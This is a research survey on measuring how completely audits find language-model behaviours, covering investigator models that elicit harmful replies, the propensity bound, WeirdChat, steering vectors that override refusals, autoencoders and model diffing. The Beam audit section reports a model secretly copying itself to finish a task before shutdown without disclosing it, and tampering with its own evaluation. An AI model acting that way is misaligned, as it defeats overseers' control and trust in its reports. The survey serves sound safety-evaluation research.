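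Plain instructions can also fail to elicit a behaviour. In another test, the small model encouraged suicide in fewer than one in 1,000 of its ordinary replies to a prompt. An explicit instruction to do so never raised the rate to 10%, the minimum that Xun and colleagues required. An auditor who only asked for the behaviour could wrongly conclude that the model didn't have it.

### Training a model to find the prompts

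Language models have written test prompts for other models for several years. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes a model that wrote questions that drew tens of thousands of bad replies from a chatbot, and warns that the method may still miss critical failures. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models specifically to write such prompts and called them investigators.

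They first gave ordinary prompts to a target model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, and trained the investigator to work backwards from each response to the prompt. The investigator then wrote several prompts for each response they wanted, and they trained it to prefer the ones that made that response more likely. Some investigators learned little more than to write "repeat after me" followed by the response. To get more variety, Li and colleagues trained a series of investigators with the reward

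$$\log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{prev}}(x \mid y).$$

Here $p_m(y \mid x)$ is the chance that the target model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, and $p_{\text{prev}}(x \mid y)$ is the chance that the earlier investigators would have written that prompt given $y$. A prompt they would probably have written gets a lower reward, so later investigators found other approaches, such as a heading that leads naturally into the response. For behaviours described in words, one stage proposes a response that fits the description and the next searches for a prompt that produces it.

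The investigators succeeded on every request in part of a standard set of harmful requests, and on more than 80% of a set of strange behaviours taken from a psychology manual. These success rates are high, but a strong enough search can make a model do almost anything on a fixed list, and many models will repeat a sentence when asked. A measure of coverage should count a behaviour as found only if it appears under inputs the researchers specified beforehand, such as realistic prompts that don't ask for it.

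### The propensity bound

An investigator is hard to train when the behaviour is rare. If the behaviour appears once in 100,000 replies, nearly every prompt earns a reward of zero, so the investigator has nothing to learn from. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, proposed the *propensity bound* (PRBO) in 2025 to help with this problem. 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab, describes PRBO as a lower bound on "how often and how much" a model's responses meet a written description.

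To calculate it, researchers use a second sampler that shows the behaviour often, such as the same model with an added instruction. They then correct for how unlikely its responses are in the original model. Let $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ be the chances that the original model and the second sampler give response $y$ to the same prompt, and let $S$ be the set of responses that show the behaviour. For a yes-or-no behaviour,

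$$\log p(S) \;\ge\; \log q(S) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_S}\!\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right],$$

where $q_S$ is the distribution of the second sampler's responses that show the behaviour. The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from those responses to the original model's own examples. This is a measure of how much the two sets differ, and it is never negative.

For example, suppose half of the second sampler's replies show the behaviour, and the average of $\log(p/q)$ over those replies is −10. The original model must then show the behaviour with a probability of at least $0.5e^{-10}$, or about one in 44,000. Researchers can calculate this bound without waiting for the original model to show the behaviour. If they search for the prompt with the highest bound, that bound is also a lower bound on the highest probability of the behaviour that any prompt can produce.

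Transluce trained investigators to write realistic prompts that raised the bound for several open models. They found previously unknown problems, such as models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages.

A low bound doesn't show that a behaviour is rare, because the second sampler may imitate the original model poorly. In Xun and colleagues' swearing example, the true rate was about 5.6 in 100,000. A sampler trained on real examples had a KL divergence of 4.3, so its bound would be about 74 times too low. The best of a set of written prompts had a divergence of 25.2, which would make the bound about 90 billion times too low. Steering had a divergence of 47.3, which would make it far lower still. The propensity bound can therefore help to confirm that a listed behaviour is present, but a low value doesn't justify removing one from the list.

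### WeirdChat

WeirdChat, which Transluce released in July 2026, is probably the best example of what a large supervised search can find. Chowdhury and colleagues looked for five broad kinds of behaviour: harm to users, inappropriate or illicit behaviour, false accounts of the model's own actions, harmful or illegal advice, and misinformation. They tested six open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and two versions of Qwen3.6.

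The search for prompts used two methods. A white-box method gradually changed prompts to bring them closer to producing a behaviour, and a black-box method generated a very large number of prompts and tested them all. Gemma 4 31B then judged each response using a rubric of yes-or-no questions.

Automated searches tend to exploit mistakes in a rubric, especially when the real behaviour is hard to produce. An early rubric for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. To correct such mistakes, a person labelled transcripts the search had found, and a language model revised the rubric wherever the judge and the person disagreed. They repeated this until the judge's labels consistently matched the person's. This process mainly removes false discoveries from the catalogue. If the reviewer sees only transcripts the search has selected, they can't use behaviour the search never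 selected to improve the rubric.

The researchers grouped similar successful prompts into more than 1,300 patterns, with over 175,000 transcripts in total. They then sampled many new responses to estimate how often each pattern produced its behaviour. The rates ranged from about 1% to nearly 100%. Some of the behaviours are fairly harmless, such as making up a name for the user, but others are serious, such as encouraging suicide or making a sexual advance to someone who had asked about cleaning.

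WeirdChat is strong evidence that these behaviours exist, since anyone can resend the prompts and check the rates. It also shows that current models have many more failures than a short list would suggest. But the number of patterns can exceed the number of distinct behaviours, since one behaviour with several triggers can account for several patterns.

The rates don't measure mass coverage either. If a behaviour appears in 1% of responses to a certain kind of prompt, and users send that kind of prompt once in a million messages, they will see the behaviour about once in 100 million messages. Formulas based on singletons don't work here, because the finds weren't independent draws. The overlap between the white-box and black-box methods would be more useful for estimating how much the searches missed, although both methods followed the same five categories.

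Every entry in the catalogue is also a response to a single prompt, so the catalogue can't include behaviours such as a model giving in after an hour of argument, or an agent deleting a file and hiding the mistake. If such behaviours made up half of a model's repertoire, even a perfect search of this kind couldn't exceed 50% count coverage. If the repertoire were defined as responses to single prompts, these behaviours would be left out of the denominator, and the five categories would set the limit instead.

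### The Beam audits

Developers' pre-release audits often use much shorter lists. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the company's first open-weight model, describes audits for four behaviours that could lead to a loss of human control. The company ran these audits with Petri in 16 scenarios.

| Behaviour | Scenarios | Audits | Rate for Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | 3 | 60 | 0% |
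| Continuing to run without permission | 3 | 60 | about 30% |
| Tampering with its own evaluation | 4 | 80 | about 10% |
| Weakening human oversight | 6 | 120 | 0% |

Each scenario gave the model a task and an opportunity to weaken some control over itself, though the task didn't require doing so. Another model simulated the tools for up to 60 turns, then scored the transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a violation. The company ran 20 audits per scenario, or 320 per model. It discarded audits in which the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, the set-up was faulty, the model never reached the decision, or there was too little evidence of what happened.

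Beam's violations for continuing to run without permission all came from one scenario. In that scenario, Beam learned that it would be shut down permanently before it could finish its job, and began copying itself to an outside workspace so the copy could finish the job. It usually acknowledged beforehand that this wasn't allowed, and it never disclosed what it had done. Reflection AI attributes this behaviour to a focus on finishing the task, because Beam's reasoning showed no sign of a self-preservation motive.

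If the company discarded no audits, a rate of 30% means Beam did this in about 18 of 60 audits, including nearly all 20 audits of that scenario and none of the other 40. Without that scenario, the company would have reported a rate of zero. The number of different scenarios therefore matters much more for coverage than the total of 320 audits. If a model resists shutdown in one out of every ten kinds of situation where it could, three scenarios chosen at random would all miss this 73% of the time, however often researchers repeated them.

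Reflection AI also warns against reading too much into low rates. Several of the models it compared with Beam scored zero in the copying scenario because they never noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. A more capable model with the same tendencies might notice and act. The four behaviours are a sensible choice for studying loss of control, and the company tested separately for other problems, such as harmful advice. But the audits would not detect an agent that, for example, invents test results to please its user, unless this affected one of the controls.

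### Where longer lists come from

The simplest way to lengthen a list of behaviours is to add ones that people have already seen. *DelusionEval* (2026) scores chatbots on 16 behaviours that earlier researchers identified in conversations with users who were becoming delusional. The behaviours include endorsing the delusion and expressing romantic affection. These are important and have real examples, but such a list contains only what researchers noticed in the conversations they were able to collect. Li and colleagues took their strange behaviours from a psychology manual, which has a different bias. The manual was written to describe people, so there was no reason to include an assistant that suddenly answers in another language.

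Language models can write longer lists much more quickly. In December 2022, Anthropic reported testing models with more than 150 evaluations written by language models and finding some previously unknown behaviours. What gets tested still depends on which model writes the questions. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions for Bloom, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. A model may also be less likely to list a fault that it shares with the model under test, particularly if both learned from similar data.

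Another source is a developer's specification, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each principle gives at least one behaviour to look for, which is a breach of that principle. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that set principles against each other, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications. These make judging difficult, because two reasonable readings of the same principle can lead to different verdicts. A specification also reflects what its writers worried about. A habit of mentioning goblins probably breaks no principle, so a search for breaches wouldn't find it.

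*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the list of principles but searches for the conditions under which models break them. It looks for categories of user queries, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles". Many users could send a query that fits such a category, even though any single adversarial prompt may never occur again.

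One model proposes categories, and another writes realistic queries for each. The tested model answers them, and a scoring model estimates how badly each answer breaks a given principle. A filter helps exclude queries that openly ask for bad behaviour. Each category's score combines the scores of its queries. Rahn and colleagues tried two search methods. In the first, they trained the model that proposes categories to propose high-scoring ones. In the second, a language model repeatedly took the highest-scoring queries so far, described what they had in common, and tried variations on that description.

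Across seven models and 12 principles, both methods found categories where the models behaved worse than in those found by random sampling with the same number of queries. Some of the combinations would have been hard to guess. For instance, questions about the future of technology were much more likely to produce claims that AI would rule humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A list of principles alone does not include such conditions.

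The search still depends on choices made by Rahn and colleagues. The 12 principles come from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and the models that write categories and queries learned from public data such as WildChat, which contains few conversations with agents. Rahn and colleagues also measure success by the worst category found, so a search that kept returning to one bad category could score as well as a search that found ten bad categories.

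Using several kinds of source should help, because a psychology manual, a specification and a set of user complaints probably have different omissions. Researchers can also estimate how much of the repertoire a list contains by comparing it with behaviours that people found without it, much as OpenAI does when it checks taxonomy coverage after release. If users and open-ended searches turned up 40 behaviours, and 16 of them were already on the list, the estimate would be about 40%, with a 95% interval from roughly 26% to 55%. This assumes that the 40 are a fair sample, but the true share is probably lower because people tend to notice and report the same striking behaviours that researchers think to list.

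## The coverage of searches without a named target

An unsupervised search has no list of behaviours, so its count coverage isn't limited by the length of one. It still needs a rule for choosing which patterns to report, because a model's replies contain far more patterns than anyone could check. This rule largely determines which behaviours the search can find. One method looks for directions that have a large effect inside the network, another for output changes that a steering vector can reproduce, and a third for patterns that are common in the model's activations. In a fourth, a second model invents tasks and tests the first model on them.

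### Vectors with large effects

Adding a random vector to a model's activations usually changes only the wording of the reply, if it changes anything. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* argues that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length must be one the network uses. Searching for such directions could therefore reveal behaviours that nobody had thought of.

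The method adds a vector $\theta$ to the activations at an early layer and adjusts it, step by step, to make the activations at a later layer differ as much as possible from their normal values. For $n$ prompts, it looks for

$$\max_{\|\theta\|=R}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{t\in I_i}\big\|Z_{i,t}(\theta)-Z_{i,t}(0)\big\|^{p}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

Here $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the later activation at token $t$ of prompt $i$ with the vector added, $Z_{i,t}(0)$ is the same activation without it, and $I_i$ is the set of tokens included. The usual setting is $p=2$, and a higher $p$ favours vectors that change a few tokens a lot. With a single prompt, $q$ doesn't affect which vector is best.

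The condition $\|\theta\|=R$ fixes the vector's length. Without it, the search could raise the score just by making the vector longer, until the model produced gibberish. To get variety, the method trains vectors one at a time and keeps each new one at right angles to all the earlier ones. This works only partly, as the 800 coding vectors showed. In the bomb-question experiment, the vectors' effects on later activations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.25, whereas unrelated effects would have a similarity close to zero. Penalising similar effects instead of similar vectors might produce more variety.

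Only four of the 32 vectors from that experiment changed the answer in an interesting way, but those four also worked on other prompts. When asked how to mine for diamonds, the model gave instructions for the video game Minecraft with one vector and rules for Dungeons & Dragons with another. Subtracting one of the vectors that had overridden refusals made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoelaces. The vectors therefore seem to correspond to general behaviours, though they can also cause errors. With the Minecraft vector, the model gave the wrong food for taming a wolf in the game, although it answered correctly without the vector. An auditor who looked only at steered replies might attribute this mistake to the unsteered model.

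The method can also find abilities. Qwen-1.8B, a small base model, received one arithmetic problem in a format that encouraged it to answer immediately. It answered 11% of such problems correctly. Seven of 32 vectors made it work through the problem in steps, and one of these raised its accuracy on other problems to 63%. A variant of the method trains an adapter, a small change to one of the model's weight matrices, instead of a fixed vector. One adapter made the model reason in Portuguese, but adapters generalised less well than vectors.

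Because the objective rewards large changes, the method favours behaviours that affect the whole reply, such as a new subject, language or style. Falsifying one figure in a long report may change few activations, so the search could easily miss it. It did miss an implanted error in which the model multiplied certain numbers it should have added. The search also explores only behaviours it can reach from the chosen prompt, so starting from a question about bombs is unlikely to find bad tax advice.

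### Adapters that change the output

Another experimenter attached an adapter to each of the 48 layers of Qwen1.5-14B and trained them to move the model's token probabilities away from the original model's. The training also favoured high probabilities for the tokens the altered model had sampled, because the easiest way to move away from the original is to make every token about equally likely, which produces gibberish. To draw the model out of its usual role as an assistant, the prompts described situations such as drunk friends talking at 3 a.m.

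Twenty training runs each produced an adapter that altered the original model. For each run, subtracting the original model's average activations from the altered model's gave a steering vector for every layer. If a behaviour is *linear*, adding these vectors to the original model should reproduce it. To test this, a language model compared the altered and steered models' replies to 96 new prompts with the original model's replies. It wrote six summaries of what the adapter had changed and six of what the vectors had changed. Each run's score depended on how closely the two sets of summaries matched.

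The scores ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86, and the experimenter counted the top five as successes. Three of those vectors each had one clear effect: more follow-up questions, more preaching, or more empathy. A fourth made the model claim to be an AI more often. The fifth seemed to be a mixture, because it added a third character to conversations but produced alliterative, poetic text when the experimenter reversed its direction.

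The test for linearity helps to find behaviours that researchers can control with a vector, but it is a poor filter for an audit. One altered model was rude in almost every reply, yet its vectors scored 0.80 and did not reproduce the rudeness. An auditor would probably care more about rudeness than about follow-up questions. However, the rude model is weak evidence about the original, because training that rewards a model for differing from the original can create behaviours as well as reveal them. Finding prompts that make the original model rude would show that it already had the behaviour.

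### Concepts missing from a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder provides a long list of candidates before an audit begins. Researchers run text through a model, select the active features that meet some criterion, such as being more active in one model's replies than another's, and read their labels. They can find a concept without naming it beforehand, but only if the autoencoder's dictionary has a feature for it.

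Rare concepts often have no feature because the autoencoder is trained to reduce its average error in rebuilding activations over a large sample of text. If a new feature removed the same amount of error each time its concept occurred, a feature for a concept found in one token per thousand would remove a thousand times as much error as a feature for one found in one token per million. A dictionary with limited room therefore fills up with common concepts. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found that the more often a concept occurred in the training data, the more likely a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet was to have a feature for it.

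Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, used artificial data to measure how uneven the division is. They made 800 features in ten equal groups, with the first group ten times as common as the last, and trained dictionaries with only 80 entries. If group $i$ has frequency $p_i$, its number of entries was approximately

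$$D_i = 80\cdot\frac{p_i^{\,1.4}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,1.4}}.$$

By this formula, the most common group gets about 38 entries and the rarest gets one or two, although each contains 80 features. Allocating entries in proportion to frequency would have given these groups about 27 and 3.

The usual score for recovering features can hide such gaps. It pairs each dictionary entry with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The score was 0.75 out of 1 in another of Song and colleagues' experiments, which had 80 entries and 800 equally common features. At least 720 of the features had no entry of their own, but they didn't count towards the average.

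Rare features are also less stable. When Song and colleagues trained several dictionaries on a small language model with different seeds, matching features had an average similarity of 0.964 among the most frequent features and 0.514 among the rarest. Overall consistency was about 0.80 for the best type of autoencoder, which is more encouraging than the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, although an average similarity isn't directly comparable to a share of features.

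Some gaps in a published dictionary may be deliberate. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary with 65,536 entries but found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest that the company that released it may have removed many harmful features. A safety auditor would probably be most interested in those features.

A more basic problem is that an autoencoder can rebuild activations very well without learning the true features. Plascencia (2026) tested this on artificial data in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, mixing 256 known features into lists of 64 numbers and training 200 autoencoders on them, 20 for each of ten settings. A feature counted as recovered if it matched an entry of its own with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The autoencoders rebuilt the data almost perfectly but recovered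 only 0.42% of the features across all runs.

Another 3,300 runs with a more usual training procedure also produced no full recovery, though a third of these had only 128 entries, too few for full recovery. Rarity doesn't fully explain the failures, since they include settings where all the features were equally common. However, Plascencia used a plain, early type of autoencoder, and full recovery is a very strict test.

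An autoencoder's type can greatly affect how many features it recovers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 known features and dictionaries of exactly the right size. Three newer types explained 67% to 73% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features. TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries for each input, recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common. Real concepts vary widely in frequency, so TopK's result may be too optimistic for language models.

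Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made more realistic data, in which some features are related or tend to occur together. They too found that good reconstruction did not guarantee good features. One type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features themselves. Their main test model has 16,384 known features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a second score for this model. The score matches each dictionary entry with the feature it follows most closely and checks whether the two are active on the same inputs. Several entries can match the same common feature, so a dictionary could score well and still miss many rare ones. To measure coverage, researchers would also need to report the share of true features that have at least one good match.

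### Tasks that another model can imagine

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round it reads a random selection from the archive and proposes a new type of task, with instructions, examples and a way to score the answers. It checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty. A program then finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist decides whether the proposed task is "interestingly new". If so, the subject attempts it several times, and the archive records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

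With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, at about \$0.10 per task. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues, but failed when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat". People judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with human ones, though they were slightly too high and less reliable on very hard tasks.

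About 20% of the proposals were still new at the end, and Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the search had not found everything GPT-4o could do. The figure is better evidence that the scientist model could have kept producing new proposals. The comparison below separates the effects of the two models.

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 |
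| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 |

Replacing the subject with a much weaker model changed the count by 5%, whereas using Claude as the scientist more than doubled it. Claude proposed stranger tasks, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. It also judged which of its proposals were new, so part of the increase may come from a more lenient standard. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists, which should widen the search but would still favour tasks that language models rate as interesting and can describe. These are unlikely to include tests for habits that the models don't anticipate, such as answering in Russian because a question mentions a lifeboat.

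These searches also used single text prompts and scored whether the subject succeeded. They would record that a model can write a legal summary, but could easily miss that it flatters the user while doing so.

### Comparing two models

*Model diffing* compares two models and reports how they differ. It needs no named target, and the second model serves as the standard for what is normal. Like Hodoscope, it misses any fault that both models share equally.

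*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this using only the models' answers. Both start with each model's answers to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program clusters similar differences, and the language model turns each cluster into a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". In the second, a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the answers, and a program finds the sparse autoencoder features whose frequency differs most between the two models' answers. A language model then relabels those features and summarises them as hypotheses.

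A judge tested every hypothesis on 500 new prompts without knowing which model it should favour. Kempf and colleagues define the frequency $f$ of a hypothesis as the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared. Its accuracy $a$ is the share of those cases in which the judge picked the model that the hypothesis named. Earlier work had used a measure equivalent to

$$f\,(2a-1),$$

which can give very different findings the same score. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1. So does one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor would usually prefer the first, because it describes a rare but definite difference.

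The other three measures were how interesting a hypothesis was, how abstract it was, and how often the judge accepted hypotheses when checking them against the data they came from. The two methods scored similarly on accuracy, frequency and interest. The language-model method produced more abstract hypotheses, and the judge usually accepted them more often in that check.

In one test, both methods found that a model trained on risky financial advice had begun to give harmful advice. The language-model method's description of this change was 100% accurate, but the behaviour appeared on only 3.4% of the prompts. Only that method found that the model's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer version used more tables. The language-model method described the tables as a way to organise information,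 while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

Both methods missed the behaviour implanted in another model, which was to assume that the user was a woman. They instead reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter and poorer answers. The assumption rarely affected the replies to these prompts, so there was little evidence of it for either method to find. A capture–recapture estimate would have overstated how complete the search was, because the two methods agreed about the side effects. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply only to the differences a method finds and cannot detect the ones it misses.

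Jiang and colleagues, whose method Kempf and colleagues adapted, were more positive about autoencoders. In their comparisons of models' replies, the autoencoder found larger differences on average than language-model methods and cost between a half and an eighth as much. Jiang and colleagues found, for instance, that Grok-4 cleared up ambiguities in a question more often than nine other leading models. Researchers can also reuse the autoencoder's readings in every later comparison.

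In another test, ten texts with unusual combinations, such as baseball rules written in slang, were hidden among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder recovered the combinations. A language model that read the whole collection found them in some runs but not others, depending on the order of the texts.

In both studies, the autoencoder findings were more detailed. The studies reached different conclusions about which method is better, partly because they measured different things. Jiang and colleagues scored differences in frequency, a kind of measure that Kempf and colleagues split in two. Kempf and colleagues also tested a stronger language-model method. The autoencoder seems better for finding a small pattern in a large collection of text, while a language model has the advantage when the behaviour is a property of the whole reply, such as its length.

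Researchers with access to the models' internals can use a *crosscoder*, an autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models. A standard crosscoder favours features that the models share, because these help rebuild both sets of activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved some entries for each model alone. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard one but usually produced more false ones.

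In real models, the method found a feature in Qwen3-8B for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama 3.1 8B for American exceptionalism. Changing the features' strength changed the replies accordingly. The standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Chinese feature and missed the American one. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that extra false positives are acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking one too many. This is reasonable as long as the auditors have time to check all the flagged features.

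### Known and unknown concepts

Autoencoders do much worse when researchers already know which concept they want. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 named concepts in two Gemma models. The detection test measured how well each method recognised texts containing a concept, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect score. The steering test measured how well each method made the model include the concept in a fluent and relevant reply, with a maximum score of 2.

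| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last row shows that much of the trouble with detection came from the features' labels. When Wu and colleagues used examples to pick the best feature for each concept, detection was nearly as good as with the leading methods, though steering did not improve. A search that relies on labels could therefore miss a behaviour even when the dictionary has a suitable feature.

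Wu and colleagues took AxBench's 500 concepts from the labels of the autoencoders they were testing, so the benchmark doesn't measure how many concepts an autoencoder misses. They point out that supervised methods need the concept to be specified beforehand, and that supervised methods and autoencoders can complement each other.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) build their argument on this distinction in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They say that the disappointing results for autoencoders come from tasks that take a known concept as input, such as "find texts about basketball players", while the encouraging results come from tasks that produce an unknown concept as output, such as "find out what makes people click on a headline". An autoencoder adds no information to the activations, so it has no natural advantage in detecting a known concept. But it provides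 thousands of candidate concepts, which a method built for one concept can't.

This explains why AxBench's results needn't discourage anyone from using autoencoders for discovery, but it doesn't show that they are the best tool for it. Kempf and colleagues' language-model method also outputs unknown concepts, and it did about as well. AuditBench's agents, which also had to find an unknown behaviour, gained more from scaffolded prompting than from most white-box tools. Supporters of autoencoders can reply that Jiang and colleagues' hidden combinations are closer to what auditors look for, which is a small, unexpected pattern in more text than a language model can read reliably.

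The evidence so far favours using both methods. Neither model-diffing study measured what share of the real differences between two ordinary models each method found, so it is still unknown which has higher coverage. Peng and colleagues also allow that autoencoders may become competitive on known concepts, where some later results were better.

### Turning finds into targets

A supervised search is good at detecting the behaviours on its list but cannot detect any others. An unsupervised search can find behaviours that aren't on the list, but it returns many candidates without clear names, including repeats and mistakes. The obvious solution is to use the unsupervised search to find behaviours to add to the list.

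In the earlier example, a supervised search with a list of 20 behaviours found 18 of a model's 50, or 36%. Suppose an unsupervised search of the same model returns 100 candidates, of which 60 are spurious. The other 40 are genuine but include many repeats, so they describe only 15 behaviours, five on the list and ten not. This search alone covers 30%. If the supervised search also found those five, the two together have found 28 behaviours, or 56%. The supervised search could have covered at most 40%, even if it had found everything on its list.

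Researchers first have to turn each candidate into a behaviour that someone else can test. Suppose a steering vector makes a model treat practical questions as questions about a video game. A testable description would be "assumes an ambiguous practical question is about a game, although the user has not mentioned one". Other researchers couldn't tell what to look for from the vector's number in the experiment, and "talks about games" leaves out the conditions. Once candidates have testable descriptions, researchers can merge those that match and record how often each behaviour turned up and which method found it.

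Next, they test the description on new prompts without the vector, and run the same prompts on a comparison model if they have one. The new prompts matter because a search through thousands of features or clusters will always find some that differ by chance in the original sample. The test also has to be strict. If it accepts 90% of the genuine candidates and 5% of the spurious ones, 36 genuine and three spurious candidates will pass. Merging then reduces the 36 to at most 15 behaviours but probably leaves all three spurious ones, so about one catalogue entry in six would be false. A test that accepted only 1% of spurious candidates would reduce this to about one in 26.

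Behaviours that appear only with steering belong on a separate list. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors* proposes a similar division of work, in which researchers use a few unsupervised vectors to explore what a model might do, then collect labelled examples of the behaviours that interest them. With these examples they can compute a more accurate vector, train an investigator to find prompts that elicit the behaviour, or write scenarios for a tool like Bloom. They can also give a judge a description of the behaviour and measure how often it occurs in ordinary conversations.

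A second, targeted search is worthwhile because a judge may recognise a behaviour only after reading a description of it, as happened with the `git log` exploit. In Kempf and colleagues' comparison of Gemini versions, the first search suggested that the newer version used more tables. A simple text search then showed that the share of replies containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Researchers can repeat the process by training new vectors whose effects differ from those of confirmed behaviours, or by asking another model to propose tasks unlike those in the catalogue. Later finds then depend on earlier ones, so researchers need a fresh sample of conversations to estimate the extended catalogue's mass coverage.

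## Rare behaviours and behaviours with hidden triggers

A catalogue can have very high mass coverage and still omit a model's worst behaviour. People reportedly send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that scale, a behaviour that appears in one reply in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day. Yet if every reply shows about one behaviour, adding it to the catalogue would raise mass coverage by only 0.0001 percentage points. A fresh sample of 100,000 replies would miss it about 90% of the time. Even if it appeared, one more singleton would hardly change a Good–Turing estimate.

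The worst behaviours are probably rarer than most, because developers tend to notice common harms and train their models to avoid them.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose researchers run $n$ independent conversations and a certain behaviour never appears. If its true rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that still fits the result reasonably well, they set this chance to 5%:

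$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a behaviour never occurs in $n$ independent trials, its rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this *rule of three* to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

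A clean run of 1,000 conversations therefore puts the rate below about 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 cases in a million conversations. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean conversations.

The 95% applies to each behaviour separately. If a model had 100 behaviours that each occurred in 0.3% of conversations, a run of 1,000 would miss about five of them.

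### How much a clean test should change beliefs

The rule of three gives an upper limit, but people deciding whether to release a model also want to know how strongly a clean result favours safety. Kaur compares two hypotheses. Either the model is risky and produces harmful replies at a rate $p_u$, or it is acceptable and produces them at a lower rate $p_s = r\,p_u$. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

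$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is risky by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence at all, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. To reach a chosen ratio $\tau$, the test needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

prompts. The table applies these formulas to a test with 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench, and assumes that an acceptable model has half the harm rate of a risky one.

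| | Risky rate 1% | Risky rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a risky model gives a clean result | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Chance that the model is risky, if it was 50% before | 7% | 44% |
| Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 |

A test that finds no harmful replies is good evidence against a fairly common harm but very weak evidence against one that is ten times rarer. Kaur reviewed eight safety test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Even on that set, a model with a harm rate of 0.01% would have an 81% chance of giving no harmful replies.

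The meaning of a single harmful reply in 520 also depends on the rate. At the 0.1% rate, it favours the risky model, and the evidence is 1.7 times as strong, in bits, as that from a clean result. At the 1% rate, it favours the acceptable model, because a risky model would produce about five harmful replies and an acceptable one between two and three.

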